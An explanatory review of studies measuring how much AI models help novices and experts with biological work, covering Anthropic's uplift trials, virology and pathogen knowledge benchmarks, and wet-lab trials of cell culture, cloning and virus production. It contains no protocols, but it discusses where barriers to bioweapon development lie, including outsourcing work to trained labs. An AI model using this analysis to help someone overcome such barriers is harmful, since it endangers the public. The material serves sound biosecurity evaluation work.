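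Anthropic ran only automated tests on Claude Opus 5, which was released between these two models, because it judged the model no more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic says that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone, even for researchers who are very experienced with language models. Better results on automated tests may therefore not bring an equal increase in expert uplift.

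### Errors that trained users miss

A small experiment shows how a model can mislead trained scientists. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Kevin Esvelt (2025) asked biologists with graduate training to predict the consequences of a new kind of biological threat shortly before other scientists described it in public. None of the biologists knew the subject. Ten used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two had only web search. The group with the model did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Many of the group's problems came from believing the model's false claims.

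With two people in the control group, the experiment could not reliably have detected an effect smaller than two standard deviations, so it provides almost no evidence about average uplift. In a more informative further test, someone who already understood the threat questioned the same model, and it reasoned correctly. The biologists had therefore gotten much less from the model than it could provide, because they did not know what to ask.

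Anthropic's specialists disagree about whether expertise increases what a user gains. Several who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded that it helped users most with topics they didn't know well. One warned that this impression might be partly false, because people find it harder to recognise errors outside their own field. After its chemistry tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that users with more scientific expertise got more out of the model. Both conclusions could be right if general scientific training helps people question a model's answers, while detailed knowledge of a topic leaves less for the model to add. A biologist working just outside their speciality might then gain the most.

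In tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others included those errors in their plans. The model's first plans were too optimistic, but it readily corrected them when someone objected. Scientists working for Anthropic who tried a similar planning task also found that they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions, and their plans were only marginally feasible.

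### Why Anthropic turned from novices to experts

Anthropic's earlier planning trials used novices because its ASL-3 threshold concerned people with basic technical training. Once its strongest models had ASL-3 protections, Anthropic still had to test whether a model had reached ASL-4, which concerned state programmes. The virology protocol trial was one of those tests.

Anthropic has since revised its threshold twice. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) separates individuals or small groups who want known weapons (CB-1) from moderately resourced groups, such as teams backed by experts, who want new ones (CB-2). In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic acknowledges that its definition of CB-2, read literally, would cover many existing models, because they make almost any scientist more productive. By June, Anthropic had narrowed CB-2 to the ability to replace one of the few world-leading specialists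 that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

The trials changed as the threshold definitions changed. A protocol for a known virus is weak evidence about new weapons, and the Mythos Preview card counts the virology trial as a test for known weapons instead. Anthropic began to compare generalists with specialists because a threshold was based on replacing rare specialists. It also changed its use of "expert". In 2025 it applied the term to participants with PhD-level training, but the Mythos 5 card calls the seven chemists with PhDs, and the teams that included PhD-level biologists, non-experts.

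These human exercises now influence important decisions. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be near the border of CB-2 and restricted access to its advanced biology capabilities. It also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, attributes most of that decision to weaknesses that people found while testing the model. Those tests are a reasonable way to find what a model does badly, but they are much less suited to estimating uplift because they had no control group.

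### Participants, tasks and models changed together

Anthropic's trials of novices end with Opus 4, while its controlled trials of PhD-level biologists continue to Mythos Preview. Both the participants and the models changed between the trial in which novices had a relative gain of 2.53 and the later one in which biologists had a gain of 1.73. Either change could account for the difference, so the comparison doesn't show that better models help experts less.

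Anthropic tested both novices and PhD-level participants with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4. The novices wrote a plan to acquire a biological weapon, and the PhD-level participants wrote a virology protocol. Comparing the two groups on the same models removes most of the confounding between expertise and model generation.

| Model | Novices' relative gain | PhD-level participants' relative gain |
|---|---|---|
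| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.53 (updated rubric) | 1.32 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 | 1.82 |

Novices had the larger relative gain with both models, and with Opus 4 they also had the larger absolute gain, 38 points against 22. This doesn't show that novices benefit more than experts, because the two groups did different tasks. In the Opus 4 trials, participants with only the internet averaged 25% if they were novices and 27% if they were PhD-level. People with PhDs in biology would surely beat novices on the same test, so the virology protocol must have been harder or the marking stricter. On a shared task, the experts' gain could have been larger or smaller than the novices'.

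The change within each group is easier to interpret. Relative gains rose for both groups from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4. They rose more steeply for novices, but the samples are too small to show that this difference is real.

In 2024, OpenAI gave its experts and students the same five tasks, so their results could be compared, but it tested only GPT-4. Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview compared an older and a newer model on one task. If novices were added to each of its three human groups, researchers could measure how the difference between experts and novices changes from one model to the next. The task would also need some easier parts, because novices might score close to zero with either model on a protocol that most biologists with PhDs fail.

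## Knowledge tests that compare assisted novices, unaided experts and models alone

Zhang and colleagues gave novices and experts the same tests, which Anthropic did not do in its trials. On a test of practical virology, novices with mid-2025 models scored 0.277 out of 1, higher than virologists without a model (0.222) and novices with only the internet (0.051). No expert in the study had a model, so the results don't show whether experts gain less from AI than novices do. On most of the tests, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices who used models. Novices therefore missed much of the help that models could give, and experts would have had plenty to gain.

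### When models reached expert parity

Models matched experts on written biology questions more than a year before they matched them on questions with laboratory photographs. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, biologists averaged 38% on more than 280 open-ended questions. Models from 2022 scored about 40% lower than the biologists in relative terms, or roughly 23%. A model first beat the biologists at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than them in relative terms, or about 61%.

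Experts averaged 44% on questions about experiments that had gone wrong. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and the best model later scored about 83%, almost 90% higher than the experts' average. No model beat the experts on questions that combined text with images until mid-2025. Most of the experts had PhDs, but the institute also accepted professionals it considered equivalent, such as people with four or more years in biosecurity policy. They may well do worse on laboratory questions than working biologists, which would make it easier for models to match the expert average.

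The expert scores on the Virology Capabilities Test are a more demanding comparison in this respect, because virologists answered questions in their own sub-areas. The test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology, many with images. Its writers tried to choose problems whose answers nobody could find online. Even with internet access, the virologists averaged 22.1%, according to Ho and Berg. The best model that Götting and colleagues tested outperformed 94% of the virologists. Anthropic says its models went from below the expert score to comfortably above it within a year.

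Justen's *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (2025) tested successive generations of models on a wider range of material, including graduate-level biology questions and questions about research papers. Ho and Berg combined Justen's figures with results from other sources. In their chart, models mostly scored below the human experts in early 2023 and clearly above them by mid-2025.

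SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that maintains the virology test, has since tested newer models. In April 2026 a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the test, higher than every expert who had taken it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to outscore all the experts. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on the virology test in June 2026. It also scored about 60% on a molecular biology test and 68% on World Class Biology, a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

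These dates help to interpret the trials with PhD-level biologists. The 2023 models in the RAND and OpenAI trials came before models reached parity with experts even on the institute's written questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 all came after. Biologists' gains rose across those three Claude models, as expected from the invented cases once models have passed experts. The match is loose because writing a long protocol differs from answering a question, and models may have reached parity on the two tasks at different times.

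### Which tests are near their ceiling

By June 2025, Ho and Berg judged that models had largely saturated two of the three tests that developers used most, meaning that scores were too high to separate good models from better ones. One was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions that they compare to a science quiz. The other was the part of LAB-Bench that developers report, which covers skills such as reading figures and finding errors in protocols. Scores of about 83% on the UK institute's troubleshooting questions also leave little room for improvement. A SecureBio researcher described many biology tests as "pretty much saturated" in a talk titled *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*.

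The virology test was the exception in 2025, and models can still improve on it, since GPT-5.6 Sol got nearly half of the questions wrong. Ranking models against experts can no longer show that improvement, because a model that already beats every expert cannot rank any higher. The ranking is also less reliable than it sounds, because SecureBio's experts often answered only some of the questions. On World Class Biology, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

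An expert who starts at 22% on the virology test could gain up to 78 points, so a ceiling effect would not prevent researchers from measuring expert uplift.

### Eight sets of tests and up to 13 hours

Zhang and colleagues used the virology test and seven other test sets. The ten participants without a science background answered questions from six of the eight over two months. The other 47 worked on the two sets that involved programming or long design problems, and most did only one task each.

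| Test | Content | Tasks | Time limit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical problems in virology | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Research skills | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| World Class Biology | Rare specialist knowledge | 20 | 6 hours |
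| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Programming for biology | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | One design problem in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |

Every half hour, participants submitted their best answer so far and said how confident they were. They could stop early if they had made no real progress since the last submission. The researchers paid them by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, so the control group had little reason to cheat, but no one had much reason to persist.

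These novices were probably better at using AI than most people. Some had worked in prompt engineering or in testing language models, and most of those who did the written tests were in-person staff. They also had access to several models and could compare the models' answers. A novice with one model and no such experience might have gained less.

### What the novices gained

Across all the tests, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% (an odds ratio of 4.16). Novices with models did better than the control group on seven of the eight sets. The table has gaps because Zhang and colleagues give some scores only in charts and some groups did not take every test.

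| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Unaided experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 | 0.411 (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 0.253 | 0.325 | 0.492 (best) |
| LAB-Bench | – | 0.422 | – | 0.605 (best) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 0.278 | – | 0.211 (best) |
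| Programming task with the largest gain | 0.167 | 0.778 | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | – | – |

Each question in the first three tests has between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it picks out all the true ones. Random guesses would be correct about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten, so the control group's score of 0.051 on the virology test may be little better than guessing. When Zhang and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, people with models still did better on all three tests.

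On most of the tests, novices with models also kept improving as they worked, while the control group's scores barely changed. More time on the web evidently did not help people who lacked the background to use what they found. One control participant complained that the available sources were far too complex to understand.

The UK AI Security Institute found a gain of similar size in a planning trial, in which people without a science background wrote protocols for a virology procedure. Their odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model as with the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute does not give the share of feasible protocols in either group, so the rise could be, for example, from 1% to 5% or from 30% to 67%.

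The long virology task was the only set with no gain. People with models scored 0.534 and the control group scored 0.582, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave everyone the key scientific paper and up to two hours to read it, so the control group didn't have to find the source, which is one of the things models do best. This explanation is reasonable, but with only about 15 people on the task, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss. The researchers also accidentally left part of the instructions out of the final section and had to drop three of its ten marking criteria.

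Models made a very large difference on one programming task and a smaller difference on another. Nobody in either group scored above zero on the third, which was too hard for the test to show any uplift with the mid-2025 models.

### Novices against unaided experts

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, including the virology and pathogen tests. Experts still scored higher on the molecular biology test, 0.325 to 0.253. This may be because the test covers methods that nearly every laboratory biologist uses, whereas few people have worked with a given virus.

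How assisted novices rank against experts on any one test is much less certain than their gain over the control group. The paper lists two participants for each question on these tests. Even if that means two people with models and two without, there were only about 120 assisted answers on the virology test and 80 on each of the other two. The 95% intervals for assisted novices would then be about 0.20 to 0.36 on the virology test, 0.31 to 0.52 on the pathogen test and 0.16 to 0.35 on the molecular biology test. Each interval includes the experts' score on that test, though the pathogen interval only just does. The true intervals are wider because the same ten people answered all the questions. The gap between assisted novices (0.277) and the control group (0.051) is far too large to be chance under any reasonable assumption.

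All-or-nothing marking also makes small differences in knowledge look larger. If every question had five statements and people judged each one independently, the experts' score of 0.222 would mean they judged 74% of the statements correctly, and the assisted novices' 0.277 would mean 77%. The control group would have judged 55% correctly, slightly more than the 50% expected from guessing.

Novices had the advantage of more time, with up to 90 minutes per question compared with 15 to 30 for experts. The extra time did not help novices without models, but it might have helped experts, who know where to look. The two groups may also have answered different questions, since novices attempted only 60 of the virology test's 322. Even so, it would be wrong to dismiss the experts as a weak comparison group, because they could use any source except language models and colleagues, and the virologists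 were working in their own sub-areas.

A more basic limit is that the study tested novices with and without models but experts only without them, so it cannot compare uplift between the two tiers. The novices' absolute gain on the virology test was 0.226, and there is no corresponding figure for experts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more people can now do work that used to require an expert. This is a fair conclusion for written questions, and it would hold whether experts with models gained nothing or scored 0.9.

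### How much of the models' ability novices used

On the molecular biology test, novices with models scored 0.253 and the best model alone scored 0.492, an elicitation gap of 0.239. The novices reached about half of the best model's score, compared with about 70% on LAB-Bench. In the invented cases, experts could gain more than novices from a strong model when novices reached half of its score, but no longer could when novices reached about 70%.

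Part of the gap comes from the choice of model. The best model on a test was not always the one people used, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most popular, received only a third of their messages. The gap can vanish when novices are compared with the average model. On the pathogen test, novices scored 0.413 and models averaged 0.411.

Most of the rest probably comes from novices overruling or second-guessing good answers. Zhang and colleagues had a language model sort participants' notes by theme. About 83% of the participants who had models described checking the models' output, and 52% described being unsure which model's answer to trust. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking is normally sensible, but it makes answers worse when the checker knows much less than the source. Vague answers and poor questions may also have contributed.

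Refusals seem a less likely cause, since only about 10% of participants with models mentioned difficulty with the safeguards. Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio and two universities, concludes from this that refusals hardly limited what people could obtain. The evidence is weak, because people may not have written down every refusal, and the same analysis of the notes recorded model refusals for 22% of participants in the control condition, who had no model.

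People with models clearly beat the best model alone only on Humanity's Last Exam, with scores of 0.278 and 0.211. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is more useful on open-ended questions. But this set had 18 questions, and 5 correct answers would give a score of 0.278. Some participants had also found questions from this test posted in full online, so the researchers stopped using it early.

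A novice could close most of the gap on these tests by copying the best model's answers. The measured gap is therefore a poor guide to how much models would help novices in practice, where nobody gives them a written question with all the relevant details and a list of possible answers. Novices' confidence was also unreliable. Those who used models and said they were 100% confident were wrong more often than right, averaging about 0.45 compared with the control group's 0.35.

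The elicitation gap for experts on these tests is unknown, and it could be smaller or larger than the gap for novices. Experts may ask better questions, but they may also be quicker to reject a correct answer that contradicts their own view, and on the virology test their own answers were wrong more than three times out of four. Earlier evidence on trained people is mixed. The gap was small for the biologists who used Claude Mythos Preview and large for Merali's consultants and analysts.

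### How much experts could have gained

The molecular biology scores allow a rough estimate of how much a model could have helped experts. An expert who scored 0.325 unaided and then adopted the best model's answer to every question would score 0.492, which is 0.167 higher and about 1.5 times the original score. This comparison is arithmetic based on the study's scores, not a result from the study.

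An expert who used the model as badly as the novices did would do better to ignore it, and would then gain nothing. An expert who always recognised a correct answer, and whose mistakes were independent of the model's, would get only 34% of the questions wrong (0.675 × 0.508) and score 0.66. The gain could therefore be anywhere from nothing to about 0.33, depending on how well the expert used the model, or negative if the expert trusted its wrong answers.

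If experts had copied the average model's answers on the pathogen test, their score would have risen from 0.310 to 0.411. That gain of 0.101 is smaller than the 0.309 that novices actually gained. Novices had much more to learn on this test, and they gained as much from the models as an average model could offer.

Experts have more to gain from newer models. An expert who copied GPT-5.6 Sol's answers would gain about 0.28 on the molecular biology test, compared with 0.167 from the best model in Zhang and colleagues' study. The gain on the virology test would be about 0.32. These comparisons are approximate because SecureBio may not have used the same questions as Zhang and colleagues. SecureBio also wrote several of the tests, so any mistakes in its answer keys would affect both human and model scores.

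Novices could also copy GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, and would gain more than experts because they start from lower scores, as in the invented full-use case. On the virology test, experts using the mid-2025 models would have needed to score above 0.448, roughly double their unaided score, to gain more than the novices did.

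## Trials in physical laboratories

Models have helped novices much less in the laboratory than on written tests. In the largest trial, which Hong and colleagues ran in mid-2025, 4 of 77 novices with models completed three core tasks that together represent building a virus, compared with 5 of 76 with only the internet. However, those with models got further on most individual tasks. So few people completed all three tasks that the trial can't rule out a sizeable benefit. No one appears to have run a similar trial with experts, so it isn't known whether they gain more from models in the laboratory than novices do.

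### Eight weeks of laboratory work

Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned them to use either models and the internet or the internet alone. The study had five tasks. The three core ones were growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were handling tiny volumes of liquid accurately and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that no one could combine the results into anything dangerous.

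Participants were told only the goal of each task. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and pick the right materials from a list that also included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, but had to work alone and could not study the subject between sessions.

Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. They later lowered the pass mark for virus production and replaced the planned statistical test with one that works better with small numbers. They made both changes before they knew who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the changes to favour either group.

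| Task | With models | Internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes | 82% | 78% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

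On the main outcome, people with models were an estimated 0.79 times as likely to finish as people without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62; P = 0.76). The interval runs from about a quarter as likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

### Why nine completions settle so little

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, and two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead of the internet-only group. Even if models doubled a novice's chance of finishing from 5% to 10%, the internet-only group would have more successes by chance in about one in twelve trials of this size.

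Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. In the control group, 55% succeeded at cell culture, close to the 53% they had expected, but only 18% succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production, where they had expected 58.5% and 42%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would have meant a rise in completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

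The researchers combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. It treats the effects on different tasks as related, so results on each task inform the estimates for the others, and it accounts for some people being better at everything. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated relative gain is 1.42. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold, is 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated gain for the core tasks is 1.32, even though the group with AI models completed them slightly less often, because the estimate also draws on that group's better results elsewhere in the data.

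The estimated probability that models helped at all is about 86%. This suggests a modest benefit, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, and it depends on the tasks being similar enough to pool. They emphasise that models probably did not multiply the success rate by more than 2.62. Even a gain well below that limit could matter. Multiplying the success rate by 1.42, for example, would raise it from 12% to 17%, or from 55% to 78%.

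### Cell culture and progress through the steps

The clearest sign of uplift came in cell culture. Among everyone assigned to a group, including people who dropped out, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without (P = 0.059). The per-protocol analysis includes only people who attended nearly all the sessions or finished every task early. Among them, 51 of 64 succeeded with models (79.7%) and 40 of 64 without (62.5%), a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025).

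The second result is weaker than it looks from its P value, because the tests were one-sided and the researchers tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. A two-sided test would have given a P value of about 0.05. Leaving out dropouts can also bias a comparison if having a model affects who stays, but the groups lost similar numbers (13 with models and 12 without). People with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average (interval 1 to 11 days) and needed fewer attempts, which gives the result some further support.

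People with models also made more progress on tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the group with models. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports the same for 16 of 17 steps. In both counts, the exception is the last step of molecular cloning.

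The lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. If models mainly helped people get started, that early lead would carry over to later steps. The researchers therefore also estimated, for each task, the probability that people with models tended to get further overall, which ranged from 81% to 96%.

The preregistered halfway mark for virus production did not measure partial progress well. Among people with models, 14 passed the final test but only 10 reached the halfway mark, which was supposed to be easier. Among people without models, 10 reached the halfway mark and 9 passed the final test.

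Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. This is plausible when the obstacle is knowing how to begin, but less plausible when everyone gets stuck at the same late step. Only a longer trial could show which situation is more common.

### What made a difference among the novices

The researchers also tested whether the benefit from models depended on novices' biology experience. They could do this only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. For each additional standard deviation of experience, the odds ratio for the benefit was multiplied by 0.68 (95% interval 0.34 to 1.36, P = 0.27). This estimate suggests that more experienced novices benefited less, but the interval is wide enough that they may have benefited somewhat more.

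That test can't show what would happen with experts, because it mostly compared people who had little laboratory experience with people who had almost none. On a survey that scored laboratory experience from 0 to 30, 84% of the participants scored 10 or less, and the average was about 5. Their average score for cell culture experience was less than 1 out of 6, and nobody reported having a doctorate.

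General reasoning ability had a clearer relation to success. For each extra standard deviation on a test of nonverbal reasoning, the odds of succeeding at cell culture were 1.91 times as high. Access to models multiplied the odds by a similar amount, about 1.8. Participants were novices at lab work, but they averaged about 115 on the reasoning test, compared with 100 for the general population. There was no sign that models helped people with higher scores more or less than others.

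### How the models helped and where they failed

Participants with access to models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day and searched the web less than the control group did. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This comparison may slightly understate how helpful the models were, because participants could choose between products from three companies and may have split their votes. Still, it suggests that watching someone do a procedure teaches things that a written answer does not.

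Models gave useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture. In molecular cloning, where participants needed help analysing DNA sequences and choosing materials, the models often gave wrong answers. As a result, participants with models first requested materials sooner than the control group, but did not request the correct ones any sooner. Over the eight weeks, they became less convinced that the models helped them, while the control group became more convinced that a model would have helped.

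Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, argues in a post for METR (2026) that such trials may underestimate how much models can help people, because many participants are slow to learn to use the models well. He notes that 40% never uploaded an image, although a model can comment on a photograph of an experiment. The real share may be lower, because the researchers could count uploads to OpenAI's and Google's models but not to Claude.

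The data provide little evidence that participants would have had better results if they had used the models better. Neither the amount of text they exchanged with models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success at cell culture. But participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit from heavier use. A trial that randomly gave some participants much more training with the models could show whether better use improves results.

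### Two pilots with 18 people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The researchers recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and asked them to get bacteria to produce a particular protein, which took about three days. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Three people with o1 and one without it succeeded on the first attempt. If o1 made no difference, a lead at least that large would occur by chance about 26% of the time.

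After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without had succeeded, according to the table of individual results. According to the paper's text, only one more person in the control group succeeded on the second attempt, which would make two. A final test found the protein in samples from three people with o1 and two without, so most of the early gap had disappeared. Specialists helped anyone in either group who got stuck, which was useful for finding out where people had difficulty, but the results therefore don't measure what novices could do unaided.

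In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that handled video and voice repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to solve this problem, but some users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Anthropic ran a smaller pilot in 2024, in which eight people did basic laboratory procedures with or without a version of Claude. It found no evidence of uplift, and both groups did surprisingly well. The procedures may have been too easy to reveal a difference, so the pilot can't show whether Claude would have helped with harder work.

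The Los Alamos researchers had a similar problem and recommend tasks that hardly anyone in the control group can complete. The larger trial shows the risk of making tasks too hard, because a task that hardly anyone completes even with a model can't reveal much uplift either. Tasks of mixed difficulty, with a separate score for each part, would be a safer study design.

### Does tacit knowledge protect against novices?

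Many researchers have thought that, however good the available information, an untrained person would be unable to make a biological weapon without tacit knowledge, such as how to tell by eye whether cells are healthy. Others think people can learn enough of it through practice, or that models can now put much of it into words.

About 94% of the novices failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even though they had equipment, materials and models without safety classifiers. This is the best evidence that some barrier remains. Real attackers would have to obtain all of this themselves and combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues also simplified some of the work, particularly the cloning. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the trial and on the written tests by Zhang and colleagues, concludes that knowledge barriers are falling faster than physical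 ones.

Virologists had expected novices to do far better than they did. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions from 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Median forecast of completion | Internet only | With models |
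|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If anything, the virologists underestimated how hard their field is for beginners. But they expected models to make only a modest difference. Their two medians imply a relative gain of about 1.3, close to the trial's pooled estimate, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a gain of 2.

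People who doubt that tacit knowledge offers much protection can point to differences between the tasks. More than half of the novices without a model succeeded at cell culture, and models seem to have helped most there, although the task supposedly depends heavily on skills learned from a mentor, such as keeping samples free of contamination. Cloning had a much lower success rate, and some of the models' known failures in that task were errors about sequences and materials. A newer model could correct those errors without any improvement in the novices' manual skills.

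Both groups did well in Anthropic's pilot, which the company took as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people have suggested, though it acknowledged that the procedures were basic. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, internal studies at the UK AI Security Institute found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model, and that models were significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts for troubleshooting experiments. The first finding is evidence that tacit knowledge isn't an insurmountable barrier, but it doesn't measure uplift without a success rate for novices who used only the internet.

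An attacker might also avoid the barrier. *From Protocol to Pipette* describes a novice who designs an experiment with a model and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice would then need much less manual skill, though the laboratory might notice what the work was for. None of the three laboratory trials tested this arrangement.

Tacit knowledge seems to slow novices down more than it stops them. The larger trial can't show how much of the difficulty was manual, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, and they chose how to divide their time among the tasks. Tacit knowledge doesn't account for the whole 94% failure rate, since missing information, wrong advice and lack of time also contributed.

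After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters answered a follow-up survey. Their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues report that 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them.

### Does tacit knowledge mean that trained people gain more?

If a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back, trained people might gain more from a model because they already have the manual skill to use what it provides. In recent demonstrations, AI systems sped up the work of trained researchers, and Hong and colleagues suggest that experts' ability to ask better questions and check answers may explain why the trial's results were different. However, those demonstrations do not show that experts gain more than novices, because they did not compare the two groups' gains on the same task.

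Suppose, as an invented example, that a person's chance of completing a task is their knowledge multiplied by their manual skill, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and that a model raises anyone's knowledge to 0.9.

| Person | Knowledge alone | Manual skill | Success alone | Success with a model | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Biologist from a nearby field | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
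| Specialist in the task | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |

The biologist from a nearby field has the largest absolute gain, because they have the skill but lack some of the knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly suggests that experts in adjacent fields may use AI to bridge gaps between disciplines. The specialist gains nothing, so training increases uplift only for people who still have something to learn. The novice's relative gain of 3 is the largest, but the novice still almost always fails.

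The ranking changes if the model can also teach manual skill. If it raised the novice's skill from 0.1 to 0.5, the novice's chance of success would rise to 0.45, a larger gain than that of the biologist from a nearby field. Experts already have this skill, so the more of it a model can teach, the more novices gain relative to experts. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether models can teach manual skill.

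There is little evidence on whether models teach manual skill. The novices' better results in cell culture could mean that the model taught them such skill, or equally that they only needed clear written instructions. The popularity of YouTube suggests that text leaves something out. Systems that watch people work and correct them could supply what is missing, although early sessions at Los Alamos showed that such systems can also confuse beginners.

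### The missing trials of experts and newer models

A literature search in May 2026 found no laboratory trial that compared experts with and without AI, and none seems to have appeared since. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still cited the trial of 153 novices as evidence on laboratory uplift. No one appears to have published a repeat of that trial with 2026 models, so the best laboratory evidence is more than a year old.

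The novice trial cost $1.9 million, and METR puts the cost of the LAB-Bench benchmark at $2.9 million. Righetti considers skilled staff a greater constraint than money, since the trial took four people more than a year of full-time work. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, whose results would help developers interpret the quicker tests they run on each new model. Adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap once the participants are in place.

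Trials of experts would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and original research has no established procedure against which to judge success. The work could also produce dangerous knowledge, so it would need stricter oversight. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting designs now, and Active Site thinks it could extend its method to other skill levels, such as PhD students.

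Researchers would need to adapt the novice trial for experts, either by testing unfamiliar techniques or by measuring speed. Most experienced cell biologists would succeed at cell culture without help, so a pass mark would show no uplift even if a model saved them days of work.

Forecasters expect the success rate of novices with models to rise slowly. After learning the 2025 result, participants in the survey by Parry and colleagues gave a median forecast that 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. An increase from 5.2% to 7% would be hard to confirm in a repeat of the same size, because it would amount to one or two more people among the 77 with models.
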